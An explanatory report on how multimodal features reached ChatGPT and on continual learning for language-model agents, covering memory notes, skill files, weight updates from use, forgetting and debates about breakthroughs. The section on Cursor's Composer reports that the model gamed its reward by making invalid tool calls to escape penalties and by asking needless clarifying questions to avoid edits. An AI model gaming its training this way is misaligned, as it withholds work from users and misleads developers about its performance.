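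ChatGPT became able to read images, use speech and generate images within a few weeks in autumn 2023. The methods behind these features were one to three years old, though their arrival could have seemed sudden to subscribers. Two of the three features relied on separate models that OpenAI later replaced.

### When images and sound arrived

The first demonstration of a language model handling images dates from 2021 or 2022, depending on how well the system has to work. DeepMind built a weak version in 2021, and in 2022 its successor, Flamingo, became the first to do well from a few examples. The first general product followed in July 2023. Speech took about as long to go from a laboratory model to a public one, and image generation took four years.

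On MMMU, which gives the clearest human baseline, o1 reached the weakest students' score in September 2024 and o3 reached the middle students' score in April 2025. Six leading models now also beat the human score for understanding documents and charts. No model in these comparisons has matched adults on BabyVision or ActiveVision.

Models still miscount objects, lose track of a tangled line when tracing it, and misjudge distances. They often cannot identify exactly when something happened in a video. Astra located events accurately in only 38.6 per cent of cases, slightly more often than a program built for that task.

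## Which parts of continual learning already exist?

Handling images and sound turned out to be five abilities that arrived at different times, and continual learning can also be split into parts. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a 2026 series of essays on the forum LessWrong, calls an agent a continual learner if it undergoes lasting updates during deployment, meaning while people are using it. The more constantly it updates, the more efficiently it learns useful things, and the better it avoids catastrophically forgetting what it could already do, the more effective a continual learner it is.

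According to the essays, an update can be stored in five places: the model's weights, its context window, a memory bank (a store of notes or vectors that the model can search), the scaffold (the ordinary program that feeds the model its input and controls when it runs), or a tool, such as a script that the agent wrote and kept. The essays count even learning within one very long context as a weak form of continual learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, is equally broad and covers skill libraries and edited prompts as well as retraining.

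By such a broad definition, continual learning already exists, and it is more useful to ask how well each part works. The parts are remembering facts across sessions, acquiring skills, updating weights from use, keeping old abilities, and sharing lessons across copies of a model. Each may exist as a laboratory demonstration, a product for one kind of work, or a general product.

### Remembering facts across sessions

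OpenAI began testing a memory feature in ChatGPT in February 2024. If a user mentions that she is vegetarian, the model can write a short note, and the program around it adds the note to the context window in later chats. The model's weights stay the same. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out, the model is only looking something up. Coding agents such as Claude Code do much the same with a file called CLAUDE.md, which every new session loads.

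*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on the potential of such notes, describes a two-level system. When a model finishes a task, it writes a few short notes that every later session loads, and longer documentation that later sessions can search as needed. Compaction is similar in that an agent whose context window is nearly full summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary.

The essay also estimates how long the space for notes would last. Suppose a model has a window of a million tokens and needs half of it for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, it fills the other half in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space lasts more than a year. A newer model could then take over the notes and compress them.

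The notes often help less than they should at present. To write a good note, a model has to predict what a fresh copy of itself would not know and how that copy will react to the note. ChatGPT's early memories included many irrelevant facts. In the essay's example, Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up a stored note about apples where it isn't relevant, while Claude ignores it. These are one user's observations. The essay proposes a remedy but does not test it. A developer could have a model write notes, give them to fresh copies working on similar and unrelated tasks, and reward the model for the copies' scores, minus a penalty for the length of the notes.

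A learner also has to replace facts that go out of date. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) tested this with eight methods on one small open model, Qwen3-8B. Two of the methods rewrite the model's prompt, two fine-tune it on examples, and two use reinforcement learning. Of the other two, one compresses material into a small add-on and one makes temporary changes to the weights. The study used four monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, all later than the model's training data. It taught the model facts that had changed from one copy to the next, then tested it on those and on facts that had stayed the same.

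GEPA, which repeatedly edits the prompt and keeps the versions that score best, did best on the changed facts, but its F1 score was only 0.24 out of 1. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. No weights had changed, so a bad prompt can apparently keep a model from recalling facts it knows. GEPA tested its edits only on changed facts, so nothing in the procedure protected the unchanged ones. SDFT, a form of fine-tuning that holds the model close to its own earlier answers, had a larger drop on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts without a matching loss on the rest.

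Remembering what a user says is therefore a general product, but correcting what the model has already learned has only been weakly demonstrated.

Some researchers would not count stored notes as memory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) divides general intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each and scores models against a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on reasoning (7 versus 0), vision and working memory, but both scored 0 for storing long-term memories. The paper describes huge context windows and document search as workarounds that hide this gap. Zero is a fair score for a model alone, but it understates what a user gets from a model that can save notes and reread them later.

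### Acquiring skills

A skill file tells an agent how to do a kind of task, such as preparing a company's monthly accounts, and may include scripts. In Anthropic's format, the model at first sees only each skill's name and a short description. It reads the rest when a task requires it, so an agent can have far more skills than would fit in its context window. People write many of these files, whereas continual learning in the fuller sense requires the agent to work out the lessons itself.

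Harrington and colleagues tested a method of this kind called ACE, in which a model maintains a playbook and adds, keeps or drops entries after each round of experience. They gave agents chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. For example, an agent might have to create a label, rename it and apply it to a particular email. A program checked the state of the mailbox after each step. A model with 32 billion weights completed 46.5 per cent of the three-step chains with the playbook and 32.4 per cent without it. The benefit shrank on longer chains, and success was close to zero at ten steps.

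Fine-tuning made a bigger difference to the 8-billion-weight model. Before fine-tuning, it completed no chain of three or more steps. Afterwards it completed 40 per cent of the three-step chains, 20 per cent of the five-step chains and 6.7 per cent of the ten-step chains. But the training examples were successful attempts by a stronger agent, so the small model was not learning from its own mistakes.

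Learning unrelated skills one after another was harder. The researchers taught Qwen3-8B to use tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then about biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved the model's results on the finance questions by almost 40 per cent, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE showed a milder version of the same pattern. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above where they had started, yet it had corrupted unchanged facts in the Wikipedia test, where holding on to old answers was a handicap. From contrasts like this, Harrington and colleagues conclude that continual learning is "not a single capability".

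Their result may understate how well written lessons work, because the test carried one prompt or playbook through all three subjects. If the lessons were kept in separate skill files, adding biology lessons would not change the finance lessons, though the agent would have to pick the right file.

Agents can also store what they learn as code. In 2025 an experimental agent called SICA edited its own scaffold and tools in response to test results, and its success rate on a sample of SWE-bench problems rose from 17 to 53 per cent. This was a demonstration on tasks that can be checked automatically. Files of written instructions are already a general product, but skills that agents discover and improve by themselves are mostly still demonstrations. Agents collectively accumulate experience much faster than any one person, but according to *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*,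 nothing has yet made them as good at whole research projects as capable people become after years of practice.

### Updating weights from use

The clearest case of a deployed language model whose weights change through use is Composer, the coding model made by Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains the model on users' real coding sessions. Cursor does this because the simulated projects in which coding models normally practise can reproduce the computer well, but not the person who gives the instructions and judges the result.

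In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version of the model and converts users' responses into rewards, for instance according to whether a user keeps an edit or complains about it. It then uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights. Next, it tests the new version to check that nothing important has got worse and, if the results are good, releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Speed matters because the training works best on data from the same version of the model that it is updating.

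In a test that compared groups of users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response time fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest and come from the company's own test, but they are evidence from real work, which most research on continual learning lacks.

Composer also learned to do things that Cursor did not want. At first the training program discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool. The model learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail, because it then escaped the penalty. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written, and the rate of editing fell sharply. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch than a simulation does,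 because users complain when their work doesn't get done. But in both cases engineers had to notice the problem and change the reward, so the system did not learn unaided.

By the LessWrong definition, Composer updates often but learns inefficiently, because user feedback is so noisy that each cycle needs a very large batch of data. Composer needs reactions from many programmers to improve by a few per cent, whereas Patel's human editor adjusts to a single audience. Cursor also expects feedback to become rarer as agents work for hours without a user's attention, although each response will then be more informative because it will be about a finished piece of work.

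Harrington and colleagues found that noise can make this kind of training fail. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days, using reports from 2015 to 2020 in order. Share prices depend on much that is not in the report, so training often rewards bad analysis and fails to reward good analysis. The untrained model was right about half the time, and GRPO made it worse on both past and future years. SDFT reached about 62 per cent on future years but stayed near 50 per cent on past ones. If the model had learned something lasting, it would probably have improved on past years too. As training moves forward, fewer future years remain to test on, so one unusual year in the stock market could account for much of the gain.

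Most companies keep weights fixed for other reasons too. If a model updated every time it got feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, as Transformer notes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that after six months, a model that learns in use will have different weights from the ones its developer tested for safety. Cursor's check before each release partly addresses both problems.

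Products that update a model's weights from use are therefore limited in scope. They work in programming, where the company sees millions of user reactions and can test each new version automatically.

### Keeping old abilities

Researchers measure forgetting by training a model on several tasks in turn and testing it on all of them after each stage. Let *R*(*i*, *k*) be the accuracy on task *k* after training on task *i*. With *K* tasks, the average change on the earlier ones, called backward transfer, is

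BWT = Σ [*R*(*K*, *k*) − *R*(*k*, *k*)] / (*K* − 1),

where the sum runs over every task except the last. A negative value means that the model has forgotten something.

In 2025 several studies reported that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Wolfe's *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* describes one of these studies, in which Lai and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on seven sets of questions about pictures, one after another, without going back to earlier data. The model averaged 54 per cent over all seven sets after supervised fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning it did about as well as a model trained on all seven at once, which is normally the best achievable result.

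A plausible reason for the difference is where the training answers come from. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards answers that someone else wrote. If the model assigns those answers a low probability, its weights may have to change a lot. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, which it was already fairly likely to write.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the tests had been too easy. Lai and colleagues had used question sets published two to seven years before the model, so its original training may have covered similar material, which would make the skills easier to retain. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on five newer sets from 2025, which covered medical images, route-finding, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts, in that order.

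They report the average accuracy on each task just after the model learned it, and the average at the end. Backward transfer leaves out the last task, which the model has had no chance to forget, so it equals the difference between the two averages multiplied by *K*/(*K* − 1), or 1.25 for five tasks. In the table, GSPO is a newer method related to GRPO, and CPO is the method Luo and colleagues propose. The last column is the average of 11 scores on general tests, which was 59.5 before any of this training.

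| Training method | Just after learning (%) | At the end (%) | Change on the four earlier tasks | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | −28.1 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −13.6 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | −17.7 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | −3.0 | 64.3 |

Reinforcement learning did cause less forgetting, as the earlier studies found, but the model still forgot a great deal. After GRPO training on all five tasks, it scored 15.3 per cent on route-finding, below the 20.8 per cent it scored before it was trained on that task.

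GRPO can include a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. Luo and colleagues argue that this protects the wrong thing, because the training program measures the drift on questions from the new task. A model can answer questions about financial charts much as it did before and still have changed how it reads a map. They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most

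*B* √(*H* × *D* / 2),

where *B* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and *D* is the average drift per token on the old task, measured as KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are). The formula shows what a developer should control, but it guarantees little in practice. With answers of up to 2,048 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, a drift of only 0.001 per token gives a limit just above 1, which rules nothing out. The drift would have to be about a hundred times smaller to limit the loss to 0.1.

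Measuring *D* also requires the old questions, which a company may no longer have, so CPO uses a substitute. After each task it marks the weights that changed most, on the theory that these matter most to what the model has just learned, and it penalises changes to them in later training. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights instead gave a final average of 56.2 per cent, hardly better than GSPO alone, so the choice of weights accounts for most of the benefit. Even with CPO, the model's score on RealworldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, fell from 68.2 to 49.4 per cent.

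In the July 2026 version of the paper, Luo and colleagues also tested supervised methods that protect old weights. On an 8-billion-weight model, one of these methods, KeepLoRA, finished with an average of 69.5 per cent, ahead of the reinforcement-learning methods GSPO (61.8) and GRPO (50.7). That suggests that deliberate protection matters more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning. But KeepLoRA's average includes a perfect score on the medical questions, which looks too high, and the main comparison in the current version does not include the method.

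Other recent results are also mixed. In *iSDFT* (September 2026), a refined form of self-distillation changed models' scores on six general tests by a median of −0.05 points, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on a programming test by as much as 11.9 points. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) suggests that approving each small update separately may not prevent forgetting. In one experiment, all 8,192 updates passed a check meant to protect earlier behaviour, but the share of answers that kept a previously learned length fell from 100 per cent to about 4 per cent on one of the models. Presumably, changes too small to fail the check added up.

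The problem is easier when the task stays narrow. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used data from Bosch covering five years and 25 product configurations. Models had to predict maintenance needs for each new configuration without getting worse on older ones still in production. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning. But all 25 configurations require the same kind of prediction, whereas a general assistant could lose thousands of unrelated abilities.

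Keeping a language model's old abilities through a long series of weight updates is still at the demonstration stage. The experiments above cover a handful of tasks on models with at most 8 billion weights. Cursor avoids part of the difficulty by testing each new version and holding back the bad ones, but this protects only the abilities that the tests cover.

### Sharing lessons across copies

People have to teach each other what they learn, but a company can copy a model's weights or files exactly. Within programming, Cursor already pools lessons in the way Patel described, because feedback from all its users goes into one set of weights that they all receive. They share the same weights, so Composer does not learn individual programmers' habits. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations and types of work.

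Written lessons are easier to share selectively. A team that keeps a skill file with its code gives the same instructions to every agent that works on the project. Text can also be reused when the model changes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that a new model can read its predecessor's notes on the first day, while a customer whose lessons are in an old model's weights may have to repeat the training on the new one.

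A lesson learned from one company's work may contain that company's secrets, which is a reason to keep memories separate. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* adds that shared memories or weights could spread an unwanted goal from one copy of a model to all the others.

The products on sale or in development that are called continual learning, or something close to it, differ mainly in what they update and who benefits.

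| Product | What changes | Who gets the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory | Stored notes | One user |
| CLAUDE.md and skill files | Text files and scripts | Every agent with access to them |
| Cursor's Composer | The model's weights | All users of the model |
| Trajectory | The weights of an open model | One customer |
| Devotion AI Labs | A separate model that rewrites prompts | One organisation |

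Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, lets a company connect an open model to its own applications, collect data on the model's performance, and retrain it automatically. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory's customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to train models for contract analysis and company valuation, and that people stay in control of the training. It competes with Thinking Machines Lab, Prime Intellect and Applied Compute. Trajectory is a second narrow product that updates weights from use, and it applies the method outside programming, but Inc. Russia gives no figures for how much the retrained models improve.

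According to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), published in December, Devotion AI Labs' software continuously learns how an organisation works, including know-how that employees have never written down. It uses this to improve each prompt before it reaches another company's leading model, whose weights stay fixed. Mark Girolami, a co-founder, thinks models fail to learn from an organisation's experience more because of how people design and deploy AI systems than because of a basic limit of the architecture. The company has only just announced its founding team, so its method has no public record yet.

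The term "continual learning" also covers more modest software. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a feature from MVTec, a machine vision company, for adapting to changes in a production environment. This is useful in a factory, but much more limited than an assistant that learns a job.

General products can therefore share written lessons, because anyone can copy a file, but only narrow products share lessons stored in weights. None of the five products trains a general assistant's weights on what one user teaches it in a day. The start-up Engram is working on this. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, its founders say they want to put the knowledge needed for a particular task or job into a model's weights as deeply as the original training does. One of them, Jessy Lin, expects such training to work alongside stored notes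 rather than replace them.

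## Does continual learning need one breakthrough?

No commercial AI product learns a whole job from one user, and researchers disagree about what it would take to build one that does. Some expect companies to succeed by improving existing methods, such as long context, stored notes and periodic retraining. Others think those improvements won't be enough because a key method is still missing.

Saying that continual learning needs a breakthrough can mean that it depends on an idea nobody has had yet, or that it will arrive suddenly. These are separate claims, though people often conflate them. Patel, for example, thinks current models lack something basic but expects continual learning to arrive slowly.

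### Patel's comparison with in-context learning

Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that progress will be gradual and that solving continual learning "won't be a singular one-and-done achievement". He compared it with in-context learning, which OpenAI featured in the title of its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 didn't solve in-context learning. Models can now take in far more input and are still getting better at understanding it. Patel expected, as he had earlier in 2025, that the first version of continual learning would fall well short of a human learner.

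He also doubts that the first company to achieve continual learning would dominate the market. He expects a partial solution that rivals will try, figure out and copy, whereas one company would dominate if a finished solution appeared suddenly. The returns from deployment probably also shrink as the number of copies grows. The first thousand copies of a model working as consultants would each learn a great deal, while the millionth would rarely encounter anything new. Patel suggests that the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies. If errors fell in proportion to *n*^(−0.1), for instance, a company would need about a thousand times as many copies to halve them.

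The comparison with in-context learning is a reason to expect continual learning to improve slowly after a convincing demonstration. Once OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 that in-context learning worked, it took about four more years for models to learn from thousands of examples at a time. But continual learning has not yet had an equivalent of GPT-3, a general model that plainly learns from use, and the comparison is little help in predicting how suddenly one will arrive.

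Nathan Lambert sees less need for a new method. He expects better context and memory to be enough, so that a model given plenty of information about someone's work will appear to have learned the job. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reaches a similar conclusion for most practical purposes, and treats this as the default path without a theoretical advance. People who run AI companies are divided. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the gap is serious, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence it would be easier to close than it looks.

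### Can six months of work fit in a context window?

In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued against relying on context, but he first set out the case for it. Managers often say that a new employee isn't worth her salary for the first six months. If a context window could hold six months of experience, the model could learn the job without any change to its weights. It wouldn't matter much that models learn inefficiently in training, because the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

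We can estimate the storage needed for six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours. A person takes about 80 hours to read a million tokens of text, so someone who did nothing but read would get through about 12.5 million tokens. At 327,680 bytes per token, Llama 3.1 70B would need 4.1 terabytes to store the keys and values, almost 30 times the size of its weights. DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its keys and values, would need 0.9 terabytes. If the model watched the work as screenshots, which would produce a million tokens every half hour, it would take in two billion tokens and need about 140 terabytes even in DeepSeek-V3's format. The company would need this much for every job the model learned, and the total would keep growing.

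Patel thinks such a store cannot scale, and that people don't learn this way. He thinks they compress their experience, which helps them generalise. Keeping everything in context reminds him of the rare people who can recite tables of random numbers years after seeing them. He also says that 30 to 50 per cent of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users, and that almost none of this improves the model, even though this is when models are used in real organisations and make mistakes there. He therefore wants the lessons from this use to go back into the weights.

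His storage argument works against raw context, but it is much weaker against notes, which are also a form of compression and could cover six months in a small part of the context window. A model might still not be able to do the job from those notes, because much of what people learn at work is hard to write down.

In his December essay, Patel described a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model to do it. Patel argued that nobody would build a training pipeline for how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. He accepts that developers should train common skills once, such as using a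 web browser, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one workplace. A note to "look for an irregular outline" might help with the slides, but it would hardly replace practice.

Supporters of the context route could reply that enough varied training will teach models to learn quickly within a session. Patel calls this an open empirical question, but he sees a discouraging hint in Amodei's remark to him that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when used with long ones. He reasons that if skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, it may not carry over from office tasks to building a business. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

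### Byrnes on what a frozen model can learn

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has made a more fundamental case against notes and long context. He distinguishes information, which a database can store indefinitely, from knowledge, which a learner builds by forming new concepts and then further concepts on top of them. He has in mind learners such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started from random weights and mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. He thinks no system of notes could replace the twenty years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert.

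In one of Byrnes's thought experiments, a transformer is trained to predict each move of another program as that program learns the video game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it continue playing. Byrnes accepts that it may play well, but doubts that it would keep improving, as the original program would, until it found strategies that weren't in its training data. The original improves because each step changes its weights, and each change builds on the ones before. A frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes in its temporary calculations. A computer with unlimited processing power could do this by considering every possible program, but Byrnes thinks no practical transformer will.

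Byrnes argues that chain of thought doesn't solve this problem, even though a model that keeps writing has no fixed limit on how long it can reason. In his second thought experiment, a model is trained on data with everything connected to linear algebra removed. It is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked questions that go beyond them. A sentence about eigenvectors is gibberish to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is. For every new token, the model starts again at its first layer with the same weights, and has only a fixed number of layers in which to make sense of the books. It would also lack the concepts to understand its own notes. A human student can return to the same page a month later and understand it because her brain has changed.

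Critics answer that a model could learn to write notes suited to itself. Reinforcement learning might reward it for finding analogies that its early layers can use, and for trying a different explanation when one fails. The stored keys and values for a good explanation would then partly substitute for changes to the weights. One critic concedes that current models would probably fail the linear algebra test and that this training would be very inefficient. But the critic doubts that automating AI research requires so much new understanding, since models already know the mathematics and computer science it uses.

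Nobody appears to have run the linear algebra experiment. The closest evidence is probably the Kalamang test, in which almost all the benefit of the grammar book came from its example sentences rather than its explanations. Byrnes would predict this, although the models tested date from 2024. A possible counterexample is a 2022 DeepMind study by Laskin and colleagues, which trained a transformer on records of other programs learning. The transformer then improved at new tasks with its weights frozen. Byrnes doubts the result because the new tasks may have been too similar to the old ones. He suggests testing such systems by using training records that stop while the original program is still improving. If the transformer went on to do better than anything in the records, it would have learned how to learn.

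Byrnes makes a serious argument against Lambert's route, but at most it shows that the weights must change, and Cursor already changes Composer's weights several times a day. Byrnes expects someone to eventually invent a true continual learning algorithm, but his argument doesn't settle whether it will be a single discovery or the last of many improvements to retraining.

### A different kind of learner

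Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants to replace more of the current approach. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says the phrase "continual learning" would once have made no sense, because all learning is continual. He estimates that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence.

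Sutton and Javed start from their big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Everything an agent knows is therefore an approximation that it has to keep correcting, and no company can teach a model everything it needs before release, however much data it collects. They consider synthetic data "a big mistake" for much the same reason. But the hypothesis leaves open how an agent must make its corrections. Frequent retraining and good notes also update an approximation, though perhaps too slowly or too crudely.

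Their confidence rests partly on an algorithm called continual backpropagation. It addresses loss of plasticity, in which a network that has learned many tasks becomes worse at learning new ones. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then repeated this with one new pair after another. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each new pair fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the 2,000th pair. Continual backpropagation keeps the network able to learn by giving fresh random weights to the units that contribute least, a few at a time. Sutton says that the ideas behind it also make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". That is a further claim, because a network can stay good at learning new tasks and still forget its old ones.

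Other researchers have tried to make the transformer itself learn during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two designs from the same group at Google. The earlier one, Titans, adds a small memory network *M* whose weights change as the model reads. For each piece of text, the model computes a key *k* and a value *v*, and tests how well *M* predicts the value from the key. Leaving out a momentum term, the update is

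*M* ← (1 − *α*)*M* − *θ*∇‖*M*(*k*) − *v*‖²,

where ∇ is the slope of the error with respect to *M*'s weights. Surprising text produces a large error and a large change. The number *α* sets how fast old memories fade, *θ* sets how strongly new ones register, and the original training teaches the model how to adjust both.

The later design, Hope, has several sets of weights that change at different speeds. New material goes into the fast ones and can gradually affect the slow ones, somewhat as in the brain. In one experiment, models learned two languages from their input, first Manchu and then Kalamang. An ordinary model lost most of its Manchu, while a version with three speeds did almost as well as if it had learned only one language.

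These designs are the best candidates for a single invention that joins the context window to the weights. The evidence comes from small models. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest pure Hope model 1.3 billion, though the group also fitted Hope's memory to an existing model with 8 billion. Even if the designs work at full scale, they would be expensive to offer to everyone. A company serves many users at once by loading one set of weights and running all their requests through it, which it can't do if each user has different weights. The essay therefore predicts that the first uses will be those where many people share the same update or a large company pays for its own copy. So even if such an invention appeared on a definite date, it could reach most people slowly.

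### Which problem is left to solve?

Researchers who want a new learning algorithm often point to catastrophic forgetting. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, 2026) argues that the field spent years on the wrong problem. Researchers trained small networks, sometimes only a few layers deep, on many unrelated tasks. Larger networks forget less, partly because different tasks change different weights, and earlier training on broad data reduces forgetting further. Even when a network seems to have forgotten a task, its inner layers often keep what the task requires, and retraining the output layers brings the skill back.

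He thinks the way companies build language models supports this, because they train the models in stages, and the models wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before. He makes a similar argument about loss of plasticity, which standard techniques reduce a good deal and which may come partly from abrupt switches between tasks, like those Dohare and colleagues used.

Some evidence on forgetting counts against Lampinen's view. Some of the evidence that Transformer reported suggests that larger language models forget more, and Luo and colleagues' small model forgot a great deal despite its broad earlier training. Developers also carefully choose the order and mixture of their training data, and test the result before release. A model that learns from whatever its users do has neither protection unless the company adds it, as Cursor does. Lampinen himself says that scale has reduced forgetting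 but not eliminated it.

In his view, the larger gap is in cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently as one might hope. If he is right, the breakthrough to look for is one that makes learning cumulative, because even a perfect cure for forgetting would leave a model slow to learn new skills.

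Lampinen thinks continual learning could arrive in either of two ways. Companies might combine existing methods, so that a model writes notes, looks them up when it needs them and later trains on them. Cost and engineering limit this now, but both improve as smaller models become more capable. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* partly supports this approach, because no single method did best at updating facts, learning skills and keeping old ones. Alternatively, the field may have to remove the boundary between context and weights. The brain has no such boundary, because its connections change over timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime. Lampinen doesn't choose between the two. He also warns that continual learning may not be necessary for a given goal, because models seem to have reached new insights in mathematics without learning it as efficiently as mathematicians do.

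### A new method found by AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, expects gradual progress followed by something closer to a breakthrough. In the scenario, companies first go from updating their models every few months to every month, and then every week. Later, when AI has sped up research, they find a more principled method that resembles human learning. He still expects events to go roughly this way, but more slowly.

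Patel had already argued against this idea in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm for learning, which people had sought for most of a century. Kokotajlo replied that AI only has to make ordinary research faster. Models that write all the code, analyse the results and suggest the next experiment could do this without learning as people do. If 5 to 15 years of work remained at the current pace, a fivefold speed-up would cut that to between 1 and 3 years.

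Much depends on whether coding is the bottleneck in research. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, says that a model may write far more code than a person without making researchers a hundred times as productive, because its weaker abilities hold the work back. Fast coding would help least if the missing method depends on a rare insight or very large experiments.

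Kokotajlo also suggests considering all the copies of a model together. Suppose models need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, and 20,000 copies collect it at a person's pace. Together they would learn 20 times as fast as one person, so a skill that takes a person six months would take them about nine days, plus training time. The method fails for work that can't be done in parallel. Kokotajlo's example is winning a war, because a company can't send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

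If he is right, continual learning could arrive quickly but not in one jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes the same distinction for AI in general, and argues that several well-known reasons for expecting a sudden leap also support fast but continuous progress.

### The missing-piece argument

AI's usefulness could jump even if no method improves suddenly, because continual learning may be the only part missing. A car with an engine, wheels and brakes is almost worthless until it has steering. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) examined several arguments of this kind, including the idea that AI may have no useful early versions, much as half a word processor isn't a useful step towards a whole one.

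Suppose that an AI worker's usefulness is the product of four abilities, each between 0 and 1, such as reasoning, long context, tool use and continual learning. The table shows how usefulness changes as the fourth ability improves.

| Fourth ability | Other three at 0.3 | Other three at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.019 | 0.51 |
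| 0.9 | 0.024 | 0.66 |

Raising the fourth ability from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies usefulness by nine in both columns. But the gain is about 0.02 when the other abilities are weak, which is too small to notice, and 0.58 when they are strong. So the same advance in continual learning would have done little for GPT-3 but could transform a 2026 model. This is the best argument that the earlier arrivals may be a poor guide to continual learning, since reasoning and tool use came when more of the other abilities were missing.

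In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave the standard reply to arguments for a sudden leap. He argued that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will normally build the worse version first. In the table, that means moving down the right-hand column one row at a time, gaining about 0.15 with each row.

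The model also shows why people would build the worse versions. If the other three abilities are at 0.9 and the fourth is at 0.1, a small improvement in the fourth adds nine times as much usefulness as the same improvement in any of the others. If the others are at 0.3, it adds only three times as much. So as the rest of the system improves, money and researchers are likely to move to the weakest part, as they have moved to continual learning since 2025.

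AI Impacts makes a related theoretical argument about thresholds, though it is unsure how well the evidence supports it. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and would charge accordingly. The speed of bullets might jump, but what buyers got for their money would rise much less.

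Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees with Christiano about how often a small insight has a huge effect. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises one of the main arguments for Yudkowsky's view. Human and chimpanzee brains are biologically very similar, yet humans can do vastly more, so intelligence may have a "secret sauce". Christiano gives this some weight, but replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans now excel at, whereas AI developers do aim at useful performance and so are less likely to leave an easy and enormous improvement unused. In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano added that small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of further work, especially in a large industry where many people are looking for them.

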